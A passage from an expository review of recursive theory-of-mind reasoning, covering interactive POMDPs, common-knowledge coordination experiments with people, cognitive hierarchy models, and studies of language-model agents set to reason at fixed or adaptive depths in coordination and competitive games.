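If an agent considers *M* models at each level and reasons to depth *l*, it has to solve about *M*^*l* POMDPs. With 100 models, it has to solve about 100 POMDPs at depth 1 and a million at depth 3. Solving even one POMDP is hard. For a fixed number of turns, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. For an endless game, no program can solve every case exactly.

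Practical systems therefore use approximations. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) represents the nested belief with random samples. Each sample is a complete guess about the tiger and Jon's belief, and the method keeps more copies of the guesses that explain the evidence well.

*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) instead merges equivalent models of the partner. On the last turn of the tiger game, Jon will listen if he thinks the probability that the tiger is behind the left-hand door is between 0.1 and 0.9. His infinitely many possible beliefs therefore fall into three groups, depending on whether they lead him to listen, open the left-hand door or open the right-hand door. Merging the models within each group loses nothing, because they all predict the same action.

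The decoy-placing defender reduces computation by storing each action's effects separately for each variable, instead of in one table of all 4,608 states, and by planning only for a sample of beliefs. It started with 100 models of the attacker and found its plan in about six minutes on a desktop computer. The 2024 version took about 16 minutes for three levels of nesting. Both are fast enough to plan in advance, but each faced a single opponent and considered only a few frames.

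### When rational players cannot predict each other

More computing power would not help an agent whose list of possible partner types leaves out the real one. The economists Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who use Bayes' rule learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning a positive probability, however small, on the strategy the other is really using. An I-POMDP agent cannot meet this condition if its partner reasons more deeply than it does, because its list stops at partners one level below its own.

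The condition can also fail between equals. Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), use the game of matching pennies. Once a day, Ida and Jon each turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Jon buys Ida an ice cream for two heads or a milk shake for two tails. If they differ, she buys him a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which coin shows heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

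Like Holmes and Moriarty, Ida and Jon cannot both predict each other correctly if each is sure what to play. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises and the other knows the probabilities.

But a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose the history of play leads Jon to predict that Ida will play heads with probability 0.127. For him to randomise, his preferences over the four outcomes would have to make heads and tails equally good at exactly that probability. By any given day there are only finitely many possible histories, so he could have reached only finitely many predictions. His preferences could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they balance exactly at one of those predictions is zero. He will therefore play one side for certain, and one or both players will be predicting badly.

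This argument assumes that the players think only about today. Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn. In some games, the probability that a player predicts for some action is substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

Bayes' rule doesn't solve the players' problem. Suppose each believes that the other tosses a biased coin with fixed but unknown odds, and considers any odds possible. Each responds to this belief by playing heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others. Neither is tossing a coin, so neither belief contains a grain of truth. The game theorist John Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible set of beliefs that includes the players' own best responses to those beliefs.

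The argument holds only if the players have opposed interests. Two friends in the tiger game who both open the right-hand door are each predicting the other correctly and have no reason to do anything else. The players must also be strict maximisers, who choose the better option however small its advantage. Players who follow the looser rule with a finite λ choose almost evenly between two options that are almost equally good, so they can randomise even when the options are not exactly equal, and a partner who knows their λ could in principle learn the probability of each choice.

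## Two colleagues choosing a meeting place: how deeply people reason

An I-POMDP agent can follow nested beliefs as far as its computing time allows. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) used a game about morning coffee to test how far people follow nested beliefs.

Anna and Tom work in the same building. They arrive by bus ten minutes apart, at some time between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. Without talking to each other, each goes either to the canteen or to their own office. They would like to meet for coffee, but they have time only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices.

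Each player starts with a bonus of $10 and loses part of it in every round. After choosing, players say how certain they are that their colleague made the same choice. The game converts the answer into a probability *e*, from 0.5 for "very uncertain" to 0.99 for "very certain", and uses it to set the penalty.

| Outcome | Formula | Very certain | Somewhat certain (*e* = 0.75) | Very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
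| Both go to the canteen in time | −ln *e* | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Both go to their offices | −2 ln *e* | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.39 |
| They go to different places, or someone goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later | −2 ln(1 − *e*) | 9.21 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

### Why no arrival time is early enough

If Anna arrives at 8:50, she is in time, but Tom may have arrived at 9:00 and gone to his office. If she arrives at 8:40, Tom must be in time too, but he may have arrived at 8:50 and be wondering whether she arrived at 9:00. Arriving even earlier adds another step to this reasoning without removing the doubt.

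| Anna arrives at | Tom arrived at | Anna knows that | Anna cannot be sure that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:50 | 8:40 or 9:00 | she is in time | Tom is in time |
| 8:40 | 8:30 or 8:50 | both are in time | Tom knows this |
| 8:30 | 8:20 or 8:40 | Tom knows that both are in time | Tom knows that she knows this |

Each extra ten minutes adds one more layer of "knows that". Even if the buses ran earlier and Anna arrived at 6:00, she would have only 17 layers. Common knowledge requires infinitely many, so no arrival time produces it.

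Suppose Anna always goes to the canteen when she arrives at 8:10. To be sure of meeting her, Tom has to go there when he arrives at 8:20. She then has to go when she arrives at 8:30, he at 8:40, she at 8:50 and he at 9:00, which is too late for the canteen. So they can be sure of never missing each other only if both go to their offices every day, whatever time they arrive. If they do this and say they are very certain, each loses two cents a round and still has $9.80 after ten rounds.

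The alternative is to go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00. If all arrival times are equally likely, they will miss each other in one round out of six. Players who always say they are very certain can expect to lose about $1.54 a round. They could cut this to about $0.41 by saying they are very uncertain at 8:50 and 9:00, but that is still 20 times what the office habit costs.

### What the players did

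Bolander and colleagues recruited 680 people online, who played up to ten rounds for money, and 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark, who played up to 30 rounds without pay. The online players lost $1.59 a round and kept an average bonus of $2.36. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Students on a multi-agent systems course, who had already learned about social reasoning, lost about half as much per round.

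Most players went to the canteen if they arrived early and to the office if they arrived at 9:00 or later. About 90 per cent chose the canteen at 8:40, and about half did at 8:50. Players were highly confident at every time except 8:50, and their confidence fell only slowly between 8:10 and 8:40. Experience changed little. Online players chose the canteen slightly less often after missing a colleague, but this only shifted subsequent misses to earlier arrival times.

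Their stated confidence cost them more than their choice of room. Suppose Anna arrives at 8:40. Tom arrived either at 8:30, in which case he has about a 90 per cent chance of going to the canteen, or at 8:50, in which case he has a 50 per cent chance, so she has about a 70 per cent chance of finding him there. If she goes to the canteen, she loses $2.77 on average if she says she is very certain and $0.90 if she says she is very uncertain. Going to her office would cost her at least $1.39. The canteen is therefore her best response to the way people actually played, and by the same calculation it is the better choice even at 8:50.

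A player who had worked out the whole argument and went to the office every day would have done badly with these colleagues. That strategy works only if both players adopt it, and they had no way to agree on it. Bolander et al. suggest that the players behaved as they did because they could not follow the chain of reasoning, or because they could but doubted that their colleague would.

The players' answers to a question after the game favour the first explanation. The researchers asked them to imagine that they could have agreed in advance on a time when it was safe to go to the canteen. An agreement would remove any doubt about the colleague's reasoning, yet about three quarters of the players named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4 per cent gave the correct answer, that no such time exists. Asked another question, 89 per cent said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common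 knowledge that both were in time. This is weaker evidence, because some players may have used "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

### One or two steps

Other experiments use games in which each step of reasoning leads to a different answer. In the "beauty contest", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If the others all choose 33, the best choice is 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. In practice the average is usually between 20 and 35.

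Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain this by assuming that players reason to different depths. The proportion who reason to depth *k* is

*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) · τ^*k* / *k*!,

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and τ is the average depth. This is the Poisson distribution. Camerer and colleagues chose it because the ratio of players at one depth to players at the depth below is τ/*k*, which shrinks as *k* grows, as one would expect if each step puts more strain on working memory.

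Players at depth 0 choose at random. A player at depth *k* believes that everyone else is shallower, and gives each shallower depth *h* the probability

*g*(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)].

The player correctly judges the relative proportions of those who reason less deeply but overlooks everyone who reasons as deeply or more deeply. When τ is 1.5, a depth-2 player thinks 40 per cent of the others are at depth 0 and 60 per cent at depth 1, so the player expects an average of 40 and chooses 27.

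| Depth | Proportion of players | Number chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 24 |
| 4 or more | 7% | about 23 |

The overall average is then about 33, so the winning number is about 22. A player who chose 0 because it is the equilibrium would lose to anyone who stopped after three or four steps.

Across 24 beauty contests, the estimates of τ averaged 1.61, with a median of 1.30. Across 60 other games, the median was 1.55, and half the estimates were between 0.98 and 2.21. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for German students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In a variant of the contest, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate. People seem able to think further when they have training or a reason to make the effort.

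The model does not suit every game. In three of the 60, players often chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps would reach. The best estimate of τ in those games was zero, but that does not mean the players weren't thinking.

### What each extra level gains

Stopping at one or two steps would be a serious limitation if deeper reasoning helped people a lot. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) measured the gain by having simulated agents play each other at four competitive games. Three were versions of rock–paper–scissors. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins.

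Their depth-0 agent expects its opponent to go on acting as before. A deeper agent can also use any shallower method, and it learns which to trust. After each round, its confidence *c* in a given depth becomes

*c* = λ + (1 − λ)*c* if that depth predicted the opponent's move, and (1 − λ)*c* if it did not,

where λ is the agent's learning speed. If a shallower depth also made the correct prediction, confidence in the deeper one does not rise. An agent therefore credits its opponent with no more depth than it needs to explain the evidence.

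Agents at depths 1 and 2 each clearly beat agents one level below them. Agents at depth 3 had only a small advantage over those at depth 2. At depth 4 the advantage almost disappeared, and in rock–paper–scissors the winner was usually the agent that learned faster. De Weerd and colleagues wondered whether three moves were too few for deep reasoning to matter, but the pattern was the same with five moves.

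The advantage shrinks because a confused opponent is hard to predict. When a depth-3 agent plays in a way that a depth-2 opponent cannot model, the opponent's predictions all fail, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a depth-0 agent. The depth-3 agent adjusts to exploit this. Its play then becomes simple enough for the opponent to recognise, and the opponent changes again. Agents gained more from remembering past moves than from modelling the opponent's mind in ordinary rock–paper–scissors, but modelling had benefits that memory could not provide in Limited Bidding.

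Results for negotiation are less consistent. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) that depths 1 and 2 both helped in one-shot trades, with diminishing gains beyond that. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2015), they let agents exchange offers until the agents reached a deal or gave up. Each agent needed coloured chips to cross a board to a goal that its partner did not know.

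A depth-0 agent did best by stubbornly repeating its offer, but two completely stubborn agents never reached a deal. A depth-1 agent prevented this by considering what its partner needed and giving way. This helped the pair more than it helped the depth-1 agent, because the stubborn partner got the larger share. A depth-2 agent could also consider what its partner would learn from its offers, and it got the larger share when paired with a depth-1 agent. Two depth-2 agents split the gains fairly evenly.

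De Weerd and colleagues also describe simulations by Devaine and others of a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. The population settled at two thirds depth-2 agents and one third depth-1 agents, so deeper reasoners did not take over. In later simulations, de Weerd found that agents gained more from modelling others when more features of the environment changed over time, because simple learners then had more trouble predicting behaviour.

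These results make the human average of about 1.5 levels look reasonable, because the first two levels bring most of the gain and each further level takes more work. The canteen game is an exception because the office habit becomes attractive only to someone who follows the chain all the way to 9:00, and each player also needs the other to have done so.

### A loudspeaker and a messenger

People coordinate much better after a public announcement, because they don't have to reason through the layers one at a time. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to play a butcher or a baker. In one version, each earned 1 by working alone. If both chose to make hot dogs together, each earned 1.1 when the price was high, but anyone who tried this without the other earned nothing. Trying was therefore the better choice only if the chance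 that the partner would try too was above 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent.

Every player knew that the price was high, but players differed in what they had heard from a messenger or a loudspeaker about their partner's knowledge. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) reports that about 15 per cent tried to cooperate when they knew only the price, 50 per cent when the messenger had given both players the news, and 85 per cent when the loudspeaker had announced it. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part in the four experiments.

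The cognitive hierarchy cannot explain the 85 per cent. A depth-1 baker expects the butcher to choose at random and therefore works alone, as does everyone who reasons more deeply. With τ at 1.5, only half of the depth-0 players, or 11 per cent of all players, would try to make hot dogs even after an announcement.

Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, used a graded form of common knowledge instead. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 how to replace this infinite list with a finite test:

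- An event *E* is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, every player gives it a probability of at least *p*.
- A fact is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, every player also gives the fact a probability of at least *p*.

A loudspeaker announcement is *p*-evident with *p* = 1, because nobody can hear it without knowing that the other player hears it too.

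Krafft and colleagues devised an exact method for finding the highest *p* that a player can be sure of at that same level. It starts with a list of all possible situations and finds the lowest probability that any player in any of them gives either to the fact or to the set of situations still on the list. It removes every situation in which some player gives either of these a probability no higher than that minimum. Each removal can weaken the players' beliefs in the remaining situations, so the method checks again until nothing more drops out. It then repeats the process with the new, higher minimum, and stops when the list no longer contains anything the player considers possible. The last minimum before that is the answer. The amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of situations, but that number can itself be very large.

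If all arrival times in the canteen example are equally likely, the method first removes the cases in which someone arrives at 9:00 or later. The weakest remaining belief is then held by a player who arrives at 8:50 and thinks there is a 0.5 probability that both are in time. Removing 8:40/8:50 leaves a player who arrives at 8:40 with a belief of 0.5 in the remaining cases, so 8:30/8:40 must be removed too, and so on until no cases are left. The answer is therefore 0.5 for every arrival time before 9:00, so by this measure Anna is no better off at 8:10 than at 8:50.

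Krafft and colleagues modelled the butcher and the baker by assuming that people try to cooperate with this probability *p*. Their assumptions give the following predictions.

| What the player has learned | Highest *p* |
|---|---|
| Only the price | 0.25 |
| The partner knows the price, but not that the player knows it | 0.5 |
| The partner also knows that the player knows it, but not that the player is aware of this | 0.5 |
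| The loudspeaker announced the price | 1 |

The two middle values are equal because common *p*-belief depends on the weakest link in the chain, which is 0.5 in both cases. People also cooperated about equally often in those two cases. This rule fitted the data better than three alternatives, including best-response reasoning to a fixed depth, whose predictions were too extreme.

Krafft and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The rule had only four figures to match, and the 0.25 in the first row is their assumption about how often the price is high, which they chose over 0.5 because it fitted better. FORRT's *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, an entry in a register of replications, describes a repeat of the experiment with 247 people, in which 39, 43, 55 and 70 per cent cooperated in the four conditions. The rise is much gentler than in the original, and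 the two middle figures are no longer equal, though with around 60 people per condition the gap between them could easily be chance.

The rule also fails in the canteen game. It predicts that people will go to the canteen half the time whenever they arrive before 9:00, but at 8:40 they went 90 per cent of the time. A much simpler rule does better. Under it, people go to the canteen with a probability equal to the chance that both colleagues are in time, which is 0.5 at 8:50 and 1 at any earlier time. This rule is at depth 0 because it depends on when the colleague arrived but not on what the colleague will decide. The difference is probably because the messenger tells players exactly what their partner does not know, whereas canteen players have to work it out for themselves.

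De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked people directly about such layers. Participants read stories or watched cartoons in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash, and rated how certain they were that one character held various beliefs. In the first study, when both characters had openly witnessed the event together, confidence was 88 out of 100 for the event itself, 76 for a belief with two layers and 73 for one with six.

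The researchers then showed participants a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and asked whether the character would be justified in believing it. In the second study, 89.5 per cent said yes if the event was public, and 17.5 per cent said yes if each character had seen it without seeing the other. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people treat a public event as "out there" and infer as many layers as they need. The 17.5 per cent reflects a weaker tendency to assume that all the layers hold because a few do. Canteen players seem to make the same mistake at 8:10. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, when they credited a character with one layer too many until the third noticed.

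### What choices reveal about depth

Canteen players, like the drivers on the narrow road, can make the same choice for different reasons. Half the players might go to the canteen at 8:50 because everyone is guessing, or because half of them always go and half never do. Those who go may have ignored their colleague's reasoning, or predicted it correctly and found that the canteen was still the better choice.

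A player's behaviour can also change while their depth of reasoning stays the same. Camerer and colleagues consider a game in which each player either joins a project or stays out. Staying out pays 0.4 for certain, while joining pays 1 if everyone joins and nothing otherwise. A depth-1 player expects each partner to join with probability 0.5. With one partner, joining is worth 0.5 on average, so the player joins. With two partners, the chance that both join is 0.25, so joining is worth only 0.25 and the player stays out. Deeper players also join with one partner and stay out with two.

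Random mistakes also make depth of reasoning hard to judge, because a deep thinker who makes them can look like a shallow one. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of a broader model in which players choose better options more often, but not always, and underestimate how well others do so. Its experiments, designed to separate these explanations, found significant evidence of noisy choice. In some games, they also found significant evidence that players differ from one another and tend to underestimate others.

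A designer who wants an agent to work with people may not need to know exactly how deeply they reason. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, studied a negotiation in which two people compete to trade with a third. Models predicted people's offers better when they included people's reasoning about the other players, but each refinement improved the predictions less and took more computing. To the researchers' surprise, agents that used these models to imitate people did better than agents that used them to compute a best response to people. One possible reason is that a best response also exploits the model's errors.

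The most direct way to measure depth of reasoning is to use games in which different depths lead to different outcomes, as Zhang and Sarkar recommend for language models. De Weerd and colleagues did this in 2015, when 27 students negotiated with computer agents in 24 games. A depth-3 program compared each student's offers with what players at depths 0, 1 and 2 would have done. The students reasoned at depth 2 without prompting when their partner could do so too, so the measured depth depends partly on the partner.

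## Language-model agents that reason too little or too much about each other

Researchers can build a language-model agent that reasons to a depth they specify, whereas they have to infer a person's depth of reasoning from that person's choices. Mu and colleagues built agents at depths 0, 1 and 2 and paired them in tasks with a shared goal. Two agents at depth 1 did much worse together than either did with a partner that had no model of it.

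Each agent is a program built around a language model. At depth 0, the program describes the situation to the model, including the partner's visible actions, and asks for the best action. At depth 1, it first asks the model to predict what a depth-0 agent would do in the partner's place, and adds this prediction to the description. At depth 2, it predicts what a depth-1 partner would do by going through the depth-1 steps from the partner's side before choosing its own action.

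### After a failed round

In the simplest task, two agents choose between options A and B at the same time, without communicating. Each gets 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. Suppose both have just chosen A, and each considers only that round.

| Depth | Expects its partner to | Chooses next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no prediction; takes the partner's A as given | B |
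| 1 | switch to B | A |
| 2 | stay with A | B |

If a depth-0 agent is paired with a depth-1 agent, the first chooses B, the second chooses A, and they score. In the next round, the depth-0 agent again sees its partner on A and chooses B. The depth-1 agent expects this and stays on A, so they keep scoring. A depth-1 agent paired with a depth-2 agent succeeds in the same way.

Two depth-1 agents each wait for the other to move, so both stay with A for the rest of the game. If both agents are at depth 0, both are at depth 2, or one is at each, they both switch to B and then both switch back, like people who keep sidestepping the same way in a corridor.

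### Matched and mismatched pairs

Mu and colleagues call two depths aligned, or matched, if they differ by one. They tested every pairing 30 times with LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They set its temperature, which controls how random the output is, to a low 0.1. Each game started from a failed round and continued for 15 more rounds, so a perfect score was 75 and choosing at random would average 37.5. In a second version of the game, instead of seeing their partner's last choice, the agents saw how often it had chosen each option.

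The other tasks involve movement. In two grid games, two agents must each reach their own target square without sharing a square or swapping places. The second grid is so narrow that one agent must step away from its target to let the other pass. In Overcooked, a cooking video game, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and then plate and deliver it. The researchers made the kitchen symmetrical, so its layout suggested no division of labour. They recorded a failed run as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in the kitchen.

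The table averages over which agent took which position.

| Depths | Points, last choice | Points, counts | Steps, first grid | Steps, second grid | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |
| **0 and 1** | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
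| **1 and 2** | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |

The matched pairs did far better in every task. With counts of past choices, some mismatched pairs scored occasionally. A pair that alternates chooses A and B about equally often, so the counts give neither agent a reason to prefer one option. A small random difference in the model's output can then separate them. Two depth-1 agents never alternate, which may be why they still scored nothing.

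### Odd and even depths

Mu and colleagues' explanation is that an agent reasons too little or too much about its partner unless their depths differ by one. In the two-option game, however, any agent at an odd depth should coordinate with any agent at an even depth. Agents at even depths choose the option their partner did not just choose, and agents at odd depths repeat their own last choice. For example, a depth-3 agent would expect a depth-2 partner to switch, so it would stay with A, as a depth-1 agent does. A depth-3 agent should therefore score 75 with a depth-0 partner, because it would predict every choice correctly despite overestimating the partner's depth by two levels.

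The experiments stop at depth 2, so they cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Among depths 0, 1 and 2, the pairs that differ by one are exactly the pairs with one odd and one even depth.

Reasoning exactly one level deeper than the other players does matter in games where each depth leads to a different action. Zhang and Sarkar designed one in which five players in a ring each ask for an amount from 1 to 20 and receive it. A player gets a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A depth-0 player asks for 20, and players at depths 1, 2 and 3 ask for 17, 14 and 11. If both neighbours are at depth 0, a depth-1 player gets 27 and a depth-3 player gets only 11.

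Reasoning depth can also matter less with three options than with two. Mu and colleagues added a third option, C, and kept the rule that partners score by choosing differently. Choosing at random would then average 50 points.

| Depths | Points, last choice | Points, counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 40.5 | 35.3 |
| 1 and 1 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 58.8 | 50.3 |
| 0 and 2 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
| **0 and 1** | 73.8 | 68.3 |
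| **1 and 2** | 53.8 | 63.1 |

When the agents saw only the last choice, the mismatched pair at depths 0 and 2 did better than the matched pair at depths 1 and 2, partly because each action now has two good responses. After both choose A, agents at depths 0 and 2 both want to switch, but one can switch to B and the other to C. A depth-1 agent that expects its partner to choose B can choose either A or C, so a deeper partner can no longer be sure what it will do.

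The researchers also raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 for this test, which makes every agent less predictable. The results therefore cannot show how much of the change came from the third option and how much from the extra randomness.

### An agent that estimates its partner's depth

An agent that meets a stranger does not know which depth will match. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent that considers three possible depths for its partner: 0, 1 and 2. Before each round, it predicts what a partner at each depth would do. It acts on one of these predictions, then checks all three against what the partner did. Computer scientists call this learning from expert advice, with each possible depth treated as an expert.

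The researchers compared two rules for choosing a candidate. Follow-the-Leader counts each candidate's wrong predictions and uses the one with the fewest. Hedge gives every candidate a weight of 1 and multiplies it by *e*^(−1), or about 0.37, after each wrong prediction. It then picks a candidate at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights:

P(*k*) = *w*(*k*) / [*w*(0) + *w*(1) + *w*(2)].

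The rules are simple enough to calculate the expected scores in the two-option game with last choices.

| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge | Hedge, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 75 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Depth 1 | 70 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Depth 2 | 75 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| An adaptive agent with the same rule | 0 | 68.2 | 68.6 |

With a partner of fixed depth, Follow-the-Leader loses at most one round. It starts by assuming depth 0, so it stays with A, which works with partners at depths 0 and 2. A depth-1 partner also stays, so that round fails. The depth-1 candidate then has the best record, and the agent switches. Hedge takes slightly longer because it sometimes tries a candidate with a worse record.

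When two Follow-the-Leader agents meet, each changes its mind at the same moment as the other. The scores are consistent with an agent that settles ties in favour of depth 0, which gives this sequence:

| Round | Errors so far (depths 0, 1, 2) | Each assumes depth | Each expects the other to | Both choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | switch to B | A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | stay with A | B |
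| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | switch to A | B |
| 4 | 2, 1, 2 | 1 | stay with B | A |

After round 4 the errors are equal again and the cycle repeats. Both agents predict wrongly in every round, even though any one candidate would have predicted these choices correctly about half the time if used throughout. Each agent is learning about a partner whose behaviour changes because that partner is learning too.

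Two Hedge agents escape because they choose candidates at random. In the first round, each has a 2/3 chance of picking depth 0 or 2 and staying with A, and a 1/3 chance of picking depth 1 and switching to B, so they choose differently with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Once they do, all three candidates predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so neither has a reason to move again. On average, they lose about 1.3 of the 15 rounds before this happens. Follow-the-Leader could get the same benefit by breaking ties at random.

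The difference was also large on the grids. Two Follow-the-Leader agents averaged 20.9 steps on the first grid and 27.2 on the second, while two Hedge agents averaged 7.6 and 8.6. In Overcooked, pairs using either rule took about 51 steps. The kitchen offers many more actions, and the model chooses among them less reliably, so two copies have more chances to miscoordinate.

In Overcooked, the adaptive agent can learn about its partner's depth only when the two get in each other's way. In one run with a depth-0 partner, all three candidates predicted equally well until step 5, when both cooks headed for the pot. The partner tried to enter the same square as the adaptive agent, which gave way on the next step. In another run, a depth-1 partner expected the conflict and waited, so the adaptive agent went ahead and prepared to put its onion in the pot.

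Mu and colleagues also tried two partners that were not language models: a planning program and a program trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The adaptive agents mostly treated both as depth 0. Averaged over different partners, the adaptive agents finished in 48 to 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed depth. The program trained by reinforcement learning averaged 49 steps without estimating anyone's depth, so the adaptive method had no clear advantage over it in this kitchen.

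### When partners are rivals

In an earlier method, *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a language model reasons about its opponents to a set depth. The model predicts each opponent's move in a separate session, using that opponent's past moves, and then chooses its own. To go one level deeper, it first predicts what the opponent will expect. The method's K = 1, 2 and 3 correspond to depths 0, 1 and 2 on the scale used here.

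The researchers tested the method with GPT-4 in two games. One was a beauty contest with five players and a target of 80 per cent of the average, and the other was an auction in which players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought. One player faced four opponents who reasoned at equal depth.

| Player's depth | Rounds won against depth 0 | Rounds won against depth 1 | Days survived against depth 0 | Days survived against depth 1 |
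|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 4% | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 82% | 52% | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 77% | 60% | 9.4 | 8.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning one level deeper than the opponent helps, but that two levels deeper can be too many. The evidence that two can be too many is weak, since the drop from 82 to 77 per cent is only five rounds in a hundred and there was no drop in the auction. Reasoning too deeply also does little harm in the guessing game. If four opponents choose 47 and the player chooses 33, the target is about 35 and the player still wins. In the two-option game, by contrast, moving from depth 1 to depth 2 with a depth-0 partner lowers the score from 75 to 0.

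The prompts changed how deeply GPT-4 reasoned. Its opening guesses implied an average depth of 0.25 with ordinary prompting, 1.18 with one level of prediction and 1.89 with two. Adding prediction steps also mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-3.5 with one level of prediction won 29 per cent of rounds against GPT-4 opponents, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-4 with ordinary prompting.

### Setting the depth of newer models

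Newer models can reason much more deeply when told how deep to go. Zhang and Sarkar tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, in four games at depths from 1 to 10, telling each model its opponents' level. Three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 to 54 per cent, but it was within one level in at least 91 per cent. Beyond depth 4, it usually stopped one level short, although its written reasoning showed that it worked out each best response correctly.

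In the two-option game, reasoning one level too deep or too shallow is the worst possible error, because it turns an odd depth into an even one, and a pair that would always have scored never does. In most contests, the same error is small.

The models had more trouble working out an opponent's level for themselves. Zhang and Sarkar gave them 30 of the opponent's past moves, which contained little random noise. The models chose the right action in 81 to 91 per cent of trials in one game, but in fewer than 3 per cent in another. They did better in trials where they considered, in their written reasoning, what the opponent expected of them. The adaptive agent avoids part of this difficulty by keeping the count of each candidate's errors outside the language model.

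Follow-the-Leader works best if partners keep the same reasoning depth throughout, and some models may do so. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. In one game, four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared pot. Human players pay in less as the rounds go by, but models of every size kept their payments level or raised them. The models also didn't cut their payments in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect. Teo concludes that a model's size sets its depth, which stays fixed during play.

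Steady payments are weak evidence of a fixed depth, because a model that tends to be generous would also make them. The finding may not extend to other models. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which cooperation collapsed in the final round.

### Two copies of the same model

Every agent in Mu and colleagues' fixed-depth experiments ran on the same language model, so two agents of equal depth were copies facing the same problem. The two-option game only required the agents to act differently, and giving them different depths made them do so. Giving them different labels might have the same effect.

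*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5, a more recent model. Two agents had to take eight targets within ten steps. In one version they had to divide the targets, and a step was wasted if both chose the same one. In the other they had to choose the same target at the same time. Some agents predicted their partner's choice and responded to it, while others just chose the most useful action. The table shows how often each pair took all eight targets.

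| First agent | Second agent | Targets to divide | Targets to take together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | No prediction | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Predicts | Predicts | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| No prediction | Predicts | 97.3% | 88.7% |
| Predicts | No prediction | 74.0% | 94.7% |

Mu and colleagues' account implies that a mixed pair should do best when the agents have to divide the targets. This happened in only one of the two arrangements. In the other, the mixed pair did no better than two predictors. The agents also correspond only loosely to depths 0 and 1, because the prompt told the second kind of agent to predict its partner without specifying how deeply that partner reasons.

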